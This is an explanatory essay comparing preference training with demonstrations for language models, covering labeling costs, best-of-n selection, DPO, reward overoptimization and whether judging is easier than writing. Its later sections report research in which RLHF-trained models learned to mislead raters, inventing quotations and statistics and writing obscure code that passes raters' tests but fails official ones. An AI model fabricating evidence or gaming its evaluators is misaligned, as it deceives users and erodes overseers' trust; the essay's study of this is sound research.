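Comparisons were a better use of labeling time than more demonstrations, even after only 5,000 demonstrations, the smallest number tested. At that point, another 5,000 labels of either kind helped about equally, but the comparisons took less than a third of the time. After 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons also helped more per label.

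This is a little surprising, because a comparison is a choice between two options and so contains at most one bit of information, while a written summary can contain thousands. But the supervised models gained less and less from each new batch of demonstrations.

Much of the time saved was reading time. A rater needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 to compare two. Raters usually compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, so they read it once for three comparisons. The researchers also briefly had people write several summaries of one passage, but they tended to repeat themselves. Even if raters had reread the passage for every comparison, the last set of labels in the table would have taken about 1,750 hours, still well under 2,170.

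This is the best direct evidence that comparisons themselves caused part of the gain. It comes from one model size and one kind of short text, and it counts only human time. Reinforcement learning also took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor for the larger Reddit model. The test doesn't show that comparisons can replace demonstrations, because both preference-trained models were first trained on thousands of demonstrations.

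### From passages to whole books

When the text is long, comparing summaries is hardly faster than writing one. A rater took over 12 hours to read a book and then over an hour to summarize it, and a rater making a single comparison would still have to read the whole book.

Wu and colleagues avoided this by breaking the task into pieces. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins the summaries of neighboring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarizes the result. This repeats until one summary remains, which takes only a few rounds even for a book of several hundred thousand words. At each step the model also sees summaries of earlier parts of the book. Raters judge its work only against the text it received for that step, so they can train it without reading the book. One such task took them less than a fiftieth of the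 time a whole book would have.

Mistakes accumulate with this method. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Later steps work from summaries like this one and never return to the original text. Raters gave the whole-book summaries significantly lower scores than the summaries from any single step.

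Wu and colleagues write that their model matched human-written summaries for about 5% of books. The figure appears to refer to the few summaries that scored 6 out of 7, so it describes occasional successes rather than typical quality.

Preference training beat imitation on whole books, clearly for the 175-billion-parameter model and by less for the small one. But the preference-trained models had learned from much more data, so this result has the same flaw as the Reddit experiment. More preference training on the later steps, where the model combines summaries, did not help. The matched test therefore supports comparisons over demonstrations only for texts a rater can read in a few minutes.

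### WebGPT and its supervised model

The WebGPT project used many hours of both demonstration and comparison work, and Nakano and colleagues tested the resulting models against one another. The reinforcement learning model won only 58% of its comparisons with the supervised model, while best-of-64 sampling with the same reward model won 68%.

The researchers closed much of the original gap between reinforcement learning and imitation just by adjusting how many times the supervised model trained on its demonstrations and how much randomness it used when writing. Other reported gains from preference training may also be overstated, because researchers have less incentive to perfect the baseline than the new method.

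Nakano and colleagues did not compare the two methods using equal amounts of labor, but their figures allow an estimate. The demonstrations took about 1,550 hours, and the 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model took about 2,700. Spending that time on demonstrations instead would have produced about 10,700 more, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the supervised model's reward score by about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, a model trained on the larger set would have scored about 0.19 points higher, enough to beat the original supervised model about 55% of the time.

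On this estimate, reinforcement learning was barely a better use of the raters' time than more demonstrations would have been. Best-of-64 still looks much better, though part of its 68% comes from the extra computing used to write 64 answers to each question. The estimate extrapolates a trend beyond the data, so a difference of a few points means little.

### Later tests on a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues studied the trade-off more systematically, with over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, instruction following, and grade-school math. They varied both the total number of examples, from 100 to 20,000, and the share that were demonstrations.

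For the comparisons they mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, it makes this loss as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

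Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, except that an output's score is now how much more probable it has become since training began. Lowering the loss makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

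Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but as the number grew beyond that, the best mixtures contained a growing share of comparisons, often three for every demonstration. These results assume that a comparison and a demonstration cost the same. For the math task, where GPT-4o produced both, a comparison cost about half as much, which strengthens the case for comparisons.

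Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in math. Before any training, the models often answered a problem with a single word or phrase. Training on comparisons led them to show some reasoning but did not teach them the required format. Using a tenth of the budget or less for demonstrations solved this and raised math performance by 15% to 20%.

The summarization result deserves less weight than the others because that experiment reused the Reddit data, so its demonstrations and comparisons had the same difference in quality. The conclusion is more credible because the other tasks showed the same general pattern.

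### Weak answers used in two ways

Another fair test is to train on the same texts by both methods. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took pairs of answers by models weaker than the ones they wanted to improve. They trained one copy of each model to imitate the better answer in every pair, and another copy to prefer it to the worse one. The table shows average scores on eight tests of skills such as math, coding and general knowledge.

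| Model | Before training | After imitating the better answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker models made the stronger ones worse, as expected. The same answers still improved them when training used the difference between better and worse ones. The gains are small, and the tests measure skills rather than what readers like, but the quality of the data does not easily explain the contrast between the last two columns.

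In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues compared demonstrations with preferences by counting bold headings. The smaller Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before this training. Training it on demonstrations with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, and training it on demonstrations with nine raised the average to 24.6. Training the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading.

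Better demonstrations therefore helped a great deal, and worse ones did harm. Training on comparisons made the model use far more headings than any answer in the data, even though it already used more than either answer in each pair. This effect is useful if the difference between the answers reflects real quality, but if it reflects a superficial habit, training can grossly exaggerate that habit.

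### When a judge is easier to learn than a writer

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, while the older procedure fits a reward model to them and then uses it to score new outputs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the older procedure tends to work better. All the preference-trained models in the paper learned from comparisons, so the experiments don't test comparisons against demonstrations, but the paper's explanation helps predict when comparisons will be worth collecting.

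In theory, the longer procedure should have no advantage. The reward model learns only from the raters' comparisons, so its scores for new outputs add no information about what raters like. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two procedures produce the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring rules as the writing model's probabilities. Training must also find the best solution in each case.

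In practice the results differed. The researchers used the Reddit posts and OpenAI's comparisons. A model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the first model on that pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this beat DPO on the original comparisons alone. The lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the model wrote new summaries made almost no difference, so the advantage did not come simply from more training.

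Their preferred explanation is that judging summaries well takes a simpler model than writing them well, and training can find a simpler model from less data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among writing models whose summaries the reward model would score highly. Their evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose among summaries about as well as one the same size as the writing model.

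They then tried two tasks on which judging a summary should be no simpler than writing one. The first was to summarize a post in two words, and the longer procedure improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. For the second, they replaced the raters with ROUGE-L, an automatic score that roughly counts how many words of a human reference appear in the summary in the same order. A judge would have to know the reference to predict that score well, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The longer procedure gave no improvement on this task.

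These results fit the explanation well, though other differences between the tasks could also have mattered. If the explanation is right, comparisons should have the greatest advantage when good work is easy to recognize but hard to produce. They should have little advantage for a two-word label, which a rater can write about as easily as judge.

Some methods learn a reward model from demonstrations and then use it in reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods beat plain imitation. Part of the apparent advantage of comparisons may therefore come from training against a reward model, whether it was learned from comparisons or from demonstrations.

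### Imitating better writers

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on the complete works of famous authors. Expert readers had preferred the human passages, but after this training, which was pure imitation, they preferred the model's.

Training a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, not counting the work of turning the output into a publishable book. Models trained on authors who had written more did not imitate them noticeably better.

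However, the passages the model beat came from talented writers near the start of their careers, while its demonstrators included Nobel and Booker Prize winners. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they did not test the model against the demonstrators' own passages because judges might have read them before or found them online. The result is therefore compatible with the usual expectation that a model trained by imitation will not do much better than its demonstrators. It also shows how much can depend on who the demonstrators are.

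GPT-4o was also a finished commercial product, and OpenAI had very probably trained it on comparisons already. Training on the books may have redirected abilities that preference training had helped develop. Training a model on the same books straight after pretraining would be a cleaner test.

Few tasks come with demonstrations this good. There is no comparable collection of excellent Reddit summaries, for example. Editors, publishers and prize juries had spent decades deciding which authors deserved attention, so the books reflected a great deal of human judgment before anyone trained a model on them.

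### Comparisons without human raters

In a Google experiment by Lee and colleagues, AI comparisons worked as well as human ones, and the researchers estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much. But comparisons of either kind still mattered, since evaluators preferred both preference-trained models to a supervised one more than 70% of the time.

Lee and colleagues report that the PaLM 2 models they used as AI judges had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. These models' judgments are therefore less likely than GPT-4o's to reflect human comparisons from earlier preference training.

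The judge did not have to be a stronger model either. When the judge was the same size as the model being trained, evaluators still preferred the resulting model's summaries 68% of the time over those of the supervised model. In a test on helpful conversation, the only judge during training was the model's own starting version, which scored the answers from 1 to 10. Evaluators preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time over those of the starting version.

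## How can raters train a model to write better than they can?

In Google's experiment on helpful conversation, a model improved by learning from scores that its own starting version had given its answers, without being shown better ones. Human raters' choices work in much the same way, since they only indicate which of the model's outputs to favor. These choices can still help by steering the model away from its bad outputs, picking out its unusually good ones, and bringing out knowledge from pretraining that the raters may lack.

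### Removing the worst outputs

Touvron and colleagues explain in the Llama 2 paper that even skilled annotators write unevenly, so a model trained to imitate their demonstrations learns from the bad ones as well as the good ones. They argue that people are more consistent when comparing two answers than when writing one. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore quickly learns to give low scores to answers that hardly anyone likes.

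One team plotted the scores of answers written by successive versions of its chat model, from those trained on demonstrations to those trained on comparisons. The worst answers gradually disappeared and the whole distribution moved toward higher scores. The plot shows the process clearly, but it is weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement, because reinforcement learning is meant to raise such scores.

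Removing bad outputs can produce a respectable win rate by itself. Suppose that 20% of the demonstrations are careless and that any careful text beats any careless one. A perfect imitator has the same mixture and wins half its comparisons with the demonstrations. If training then removes the careless outputs and changes nothing else, the model wins every comparison with a careless demonstration and half of the rest:

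$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The model wins 60% of the time without writing anything better than an ordinary careful demonstration. This is close to the 61% win rate of OpenAI's smaller preference-trained model against the Reddit posters. Matching the larger model's 70% in this way would require 40% of the demonstrations to be careless.

The scores for single summaries suggest that preference training did more than remove a few failures. It raised the larger model's share of perfect overall scores from 20% to 45%. Discarding bad summaries would also raise that share, but matching this rise would require discarding the worst 56%.

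### Choosing among many attempts

Best-of-n is the simplest way to see what selection can do, because the model itself doesn't change. Suppose every text has a true quality, and the quality of the reference texts follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's texts vary just as much but average 0.25 lower. The difference in quality between a random model text and a random reference text then has an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the model's win rate is

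$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.25}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.43$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The large supervised summarizer had the same win rate against the Reddit posters.

Now suppose the model writes four texts for each prompt and a perfect judge picks the best. The reference text wins only if it beats all four. If its quality is $r$, it beats any one of them with probability $\Phi(r+0.25)$ and all four with that probability raised to the fourth power. Averaging over the possible values of $r$, with $\varphi$ as the standard normal density, gives the model's new win rate:

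$$1 - \int \Phi(r+0.25)^4\,\varphi(r)\,dr \approx 0.74$$

A model that usually lost now wins almost three-quarters of its comparisons, although the judge has not written a word.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge sees each text's quality plus a random error, large enough that the judge picks the better of two model texts only 73% of the time. The texts this judge chooses from sets of four then win 63% of the time. This judge would need to choose from about 12 texts to do as well as the perfect judge does with four.

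| Judge | Texts to choose from | Average quality of the chosen text | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.25 | 43% |
| Right on 73% of pairs | 4 | 0.43 | 63% |
| Perfect | 4 | 0.78 | 74% |
| Right on 73% of pairs | 12 | 0.83 | 74% |

The 73% matches how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on a subset of the Reddit comparisons. Researchers can agree and still be wrong, so the example shows how selection works but doesn't predict a real result.

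The imperfect judge also overestimates the texts it picks, because it is more likely to pick a text it has overrated. In this example, only about 44% of a chosen text's apparent advantage over the model's average is real, and the rest is the judge's error.

If the model's texts are exactly as good as the references, the result is simpler. The reference and the model's $n$ texts are then $n+1$ draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best. With a perfect judge, the model therefore wins with probability

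$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 80% for $n=4$ and 98.5% for $n=64$. This doesn't require quality to follow a normal distribution.

WebGPT can be used to check this formula, because OpenAI compared the answer its reward model ranked best out of 64 with an ordinary answer from the same model. With a perfect judge, the win rate would have been 98.5%, but it was 68%. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes by the people who made the final comparison, which pull any win rate toward 50%. If both the reward model and those raters were right on 73% of pairs, the normal model would predict a win rate of about 77%. The reward model may have been less accurate than that, or the 64 answers may have been too similar to tell apart reliably.

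### How far selection can move a model

Stiennon and colleagues use an exact formula for how far best-of-n moves the outputs from those of the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If a share $u$ of the texts that the model might write are worse than a given text, picking the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of getting that text by $n u^{n-1}$. With four attempts, a median text becomes half as likely and the best text four times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen texts gives the formula.

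The same factor explains how selection can both remove bad outputs and favor excellent ones. If a perfect judge picks the best of four attempts, the chosen text comes from the worst quarter of the model's outputs about 0.4% of the time and from the best quarter 68% of the time.

The divergence is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 3.2 for the best of 64. The larger summarization model reached 14 through reinforcement learning, and best-of-n would need about 3.3 million attempts per post to reach the same divergence.

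No text becomes more than $n$ times as likely under best-of-n, so a text that the model could never write remains impossible. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar limit. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the standard formula for the model that this training would produce if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

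Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of writing text $y$ in response to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The reward only rescales the starting model's probabilities, so a text that starts with probability zero stays at zero under any finite reward.

In practice, this limit is looser than it sounds, because language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. The larger summarizer's outputs were typically more than a million times as probable after reinforcement learning as before it. A summary the original model "could already write" can therefore be so improbable that nobody would have seen the model write it.

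The formula also implies that a model has to become less like the people it imitates to please raters more than they do. Yuan and colleagues tested this on questions from online forums, each with several answers that other people had voted on. They trained some copies of a model on all the answers equally and others with extra weight on the popular ones. The extra weight made the models better at predicting which of two new answers people would prefer, but worse at predicting what people would write. Favoring the unpopular answers also made models worse at predicting what people would write, so moving away from ordinary human writing is an improvement only if the model moves toward answers people prefer.

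Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, draws a similar conclusion from an economic model. Reweighting outputs this way improves them when the reward tracks real quality, but can amplify errors when it doesn't.

### Knowledge the raters don't have

Raters can select good texts only if the model produces some, and most of what the model draws on to write them comes from pretraining. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Assuming three words for every four tokens, someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 500 lifetimes of 70 years to read that much.

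Raters supply far less information. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset contain at most about 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of plain text. That is enough to convey what people want from a summary, but far too little to teach a model English or what people usually worry about before a wedding.

Touvron and colleagues suggest that a model may write in ways that even the best annotators would not have thought of, and that people can still give useful feedback on the results. In Anthropic's test, for example, a rater who knew no more about fracking than the freelance writer could still see that the model's reply answered the fracking question, but would have had more trouble telling whether the explanation was right.

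Touvron and colleagues also report that their chat model used several software tools in sequence, although no annotator had labeled examples of tool use. They give only one illustration, and the pretraining text may well have described similar tools. If so, later training could bring out this ability without teaching it.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model can hold the knowledge of many specialists. They generated a large network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, so a language model couldn't have learned the facts earlier. They then simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to imitate short paragraphs from these simulated experts.

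The model answered almost every question correctly when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about subjects they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. Experts on the real internet probably do write mainly about what they know, at least to some extent. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than most people do. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well.

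In these tests, a model could store more knowledge than any single expert had, but combining that knowledge was harder. Some questions required two facts known by different experts, such as where someone's teacher was born when one expert knew who the teacher was and another knew the birthplace. A larger, 1-billion-parameter model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step.

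### Beating the demonstrators without comparisons

A model trained only on demonstrations can sometimes do better than everyone who wrote them, although Touvron and colleagues write that the best annotators' writing ability sets the upper limit for such a model. If many people make different mistakes, the model can beat every one of them by giving the answer they most often agree on.

The model does this through a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in its choices. If the model has learned to give answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ changes that probability to

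$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of people give the right answer to a question, and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly is also right 40% of the time. It is right 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and almost always near zero. Lowering the temperature helps here because people make different mistakes. If 45% had given the same wrong answer, a temperature near zero would make the model wrong almost every time.

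Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Transcendence* and tested it with chess. They proved that if each expert contributes equally to every kind of question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of the experts' scores.

The researchers trained small language models on games from Lichess, a chess website. Each game appeared as a string of moves, and the models learned to predict the next character without a board or an explanation of the rules. The researchers trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

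At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage would normally be expected to score about 95%, so the model trained on the weaker group played much better than the players it learned from. At temperature 1, it had no such advantage.

Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments. A near-zero temperature raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated with Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points in an average position but by more than 5 in some. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make one serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

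The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. If most players at that level don't understand something, their consensus won't reveal it. The stronger group's moves were also less varied, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

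Abreu and colleagues got a more extreme result with their invented facts. They trained a model on 100 simulated experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. At temperature 0, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, it did little better than the experts.

Consensus is harder to define for writing than for a chess move or a date, which a hundred people could agree on, because they would almost never write the same summary. A low temperature makes the model choose the most probable next word each time, which may produce a typical summary but not a good one. Stiennon and colleagues found that temperature 0 worked best for their summarizers and used it in their final tests. The large supervised model still won only 43% of its comparisons with the Reddit posters, so consensus can't explain the preference-trained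 models' success.

In the same study, T5 beat the news references after learning only to imitate them, and its use of beam search may explain why. Beam search extends several partial texts at once to look for a highly probable complete one. A minority of very bad references had lowered the human average, and a method that favors probable text could have avoided some of their unusual faults.

WebGPT's researchers also allowed that a model trained only to imitate its demonstrators might beat them if it was less noisy than they were. But they didn't expect this, so they took their model's 56% win rate against its demonstrators as a sign that comparisons were essential. Their supervised model probably didn't beat the demonstrators, given its estimated win rate of 37%.

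Preference training may teach a model when to settle on one answer. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. After preference training, the model gave much the same answers to the factual prompts even at high temperatures, while its responses to the creative prompts still varied.

### Is judging easier than writing?

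Comparisons help only if raters can tell better texts from worse ones. Touvron and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing raters to people who can appreciate and criticize art without being accomplished artists. But ordinary readers and trained writers chose differently when they compared literary passages, so people may be able to criticize writing without judging it well.

Wei gives more clear-cut cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a visitor can soon tell whether it works.

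Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that people conclude checking is easier than producing because they think about problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many have in mind the computer science conjecture that P does not equal NP. NP is roughly the class of problems with easily checked solutions, so the conjecture doesn't cover problems outside it. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. This is trivial, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

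Several commenters replied that this comparison is unfair because the writer can choose any program, while the checker has to deal with every possible one. A model answering a prompt is in a different position from the writer because someone else has chosen the question.

One commenter argued that a judge can refuse hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need to measure a pile that is barely tall enough, and can ask for a taller one. Someone who asks for a program that stops can send back any program too confusing to assess. This argument fits preference training well, because raters only have to choose between two texts. A text with obvious merits will tend to beat one whose merits are hard to see, so training pushes the model toward work that raters can evaluate, but some excellent, difficult work will lose.

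Another answer is to ask the model for evidence along with its solution, which can make the solution easier to check. Few people would recognize 8,633 as the product of two primes, but given the primes 89 and 97, they could confirm it with one multiplication. WebGPT's references similarly let raters check claims against quoted passages. A quoted passage is weaker evidence than a multiplication, however, because the source may be wrong.

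A more technical reply was that checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem independently. That is correct for a question with a definite answer, but it doesn't help much in the case that matters here, where the rater could not have produced the answer.

Wentworth's best response is that a judge who rejects unclear cases can still accept a bad solution that looks clearly good, and an adversary will look for such solutions. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any intention to deceive, because it searches for outputs that score well, and some score well only because the judge is mistaken. The imperfect judge choosing among four texts overrated its picks even though those texts had not been optimized.

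Judging is also easier when some mistakes are acceptable. Wentworth points out that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Similarly, training on the preferences of a rater who is wrong about more than a quarter of pairs can still turn a losing model into a winning one, but nobody should rely on that rater to certify that an answer contains no errors.

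Confirming a fault can also be easier than finding one. For example, a security flaw in a program can be extremely hard to find, but much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike uses this point to argue that language models could help people evaluate large programs by pointing out possible bugs. One of Wentworth's commenters noted that this still leaves the problem of knowing when no faults remain.

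In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a much wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the Reddit experiment, to this question. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, so most kinds of work could be delegated safely. The success of preference training on summaries doesn't settle that disagreement, because summaries are unusually easy to check.

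Judging an answer is most clearly easier than writing one when everything the rater needs is on the page. A rater can read a short post and see which of two summaries leaves out the main point, or whether a reply follows its instructions. This is why raters could compare summaries of short book passages much faster than they could write them. Judging is also easier when an answer can be tested, as with a sudoku grid or a program that has to produce a known result.

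Judging has less of an advantage over writing when it requires research or a lot of reading. Comparing two WebGPT answers took about two-thirds as long as writing one, because raters had to check references, and comparing summaries of a whole book requires reading the book first. The advantage also shrinks when the writing is trivial, as with a two-word summary.

The claim is least reliable when quality depends on something the rater can't see. A fluent medical answer may leave out a rare but dangerous drug interaction, and a rater who has never heard of it won't notice the omission. Software that works in a demonstration may contain a security hole, and ruling one out can take longer than writing the program carefully.

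## Is the preferred output actually the better one?

To find out whether raters are right, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on their ratings. There is no answer key for a summary of a stranger's post, but some other tasks can be checked. Researchers can compare a rater's verdict on a multiple-choice answer with the correct choice, run a program the rater approved, or carry out a research idea that experts rated highly.

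Preference training can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts what raters like, or because the raters misjudge what is good. Raters can see the damage in the first case but not in the second, because their own judgment is at fault.

### When the reward model is wrong

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimized too far against their reward model to find out when it would stop being useful. They trained summarizers against an early version of the model with KL penalties of different strengths, where a weaker penalty allowed heavier optimization. Raters then compared each summarizer's output with the posters' own summaries.

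Light optimization improved the summaries, according to the raters. With further optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to like a summary less the higher the reward model scored it. One of these summarizers reached a divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the larger model in the main results. Heavy optimization typically produces garbled summaries like the one about a 28-year-old and gymnastics.

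The reward model was quite good at judging ordinary summaries. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a human summary, the larger final version of the model preferred the original 97% of the time. In the test of small edits, it preferred the improved version 83% of the time overall, almost as often as people did (84%). But a reward model that judges ordinary summaries well can still fail under heavy optimization.

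Stiennon and colleagues saw the same problem with ROUGE, an automatic score based on words shared with a human reference. When they used best-of-n to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between supervised summaries. For preference-trained summaries, agreement was only about 50%, which is no better than chance, so a measure that works on one set of texts can fail on better ones.

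This kind of failure is fairly easy to discover because the win rate falls when people read the outputs. Researchers can then strengthen the penalty or collect new comparisons. The failure is a good reason to distrust reward scores, but not win rates measured with human raters. Stiennon and colleagues thought that made-up facts in summaries were also easy to spot, but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler.

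### When the raters are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes that raters would miss, using two tasks where they could check whether an output was correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training that uses reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the most popular wrong answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

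The researchers first trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, raters had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

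The raters were reasonably well qualified. For reading, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They trained the raters, dropped careless ones, and paid more for correct verdicts.

Raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. They had 3 minutes to judge a reading answer. They could see the passage, but reading all of it at 250 words a minute would have taken about 15 minutes. They had 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

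| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how much more convincing the wrong outputs became.

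The figures also show where the extra approvals went. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The approval rate $a$ and the error rate $e$ are then

$$a = ct + (1-c)f, \qquad e = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$$

If $c$ stays the same, approving more correct outputs raises $a$ and lowers $e$ by the same amount, while approving more wrong ones raises both equally. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their error rate ended up above the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

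Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain it either.

### How wrong outputs became convincing

One question asked what redirecting funds toward open-access journals would do. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers having more money. Afterward, it gave the same wrong answer but added invented quotations, one claiming that a move to open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics".

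The model also made up evidence before this training, but raters often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of its earlier arguments began in support of one answer and ended in support of the other. Its arguments were more consistent after the training, so raters lost an easy way to recognize a wrong answer.

After training, the model's programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't find a mistake by reading the code had to rely on their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

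Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this model it did little better than guessing.

As a control, they trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated human judgment. This time correctness improved, and raters approved wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary training. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs so convincing.

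The control also shows that raters can miss a real improvement. The models were correct more often, but raters' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not encourage good arguments, and raters often marked themselves unsure. Ranking by approval would have placed the models that had hardly improved above these.

### Was the training realistic?

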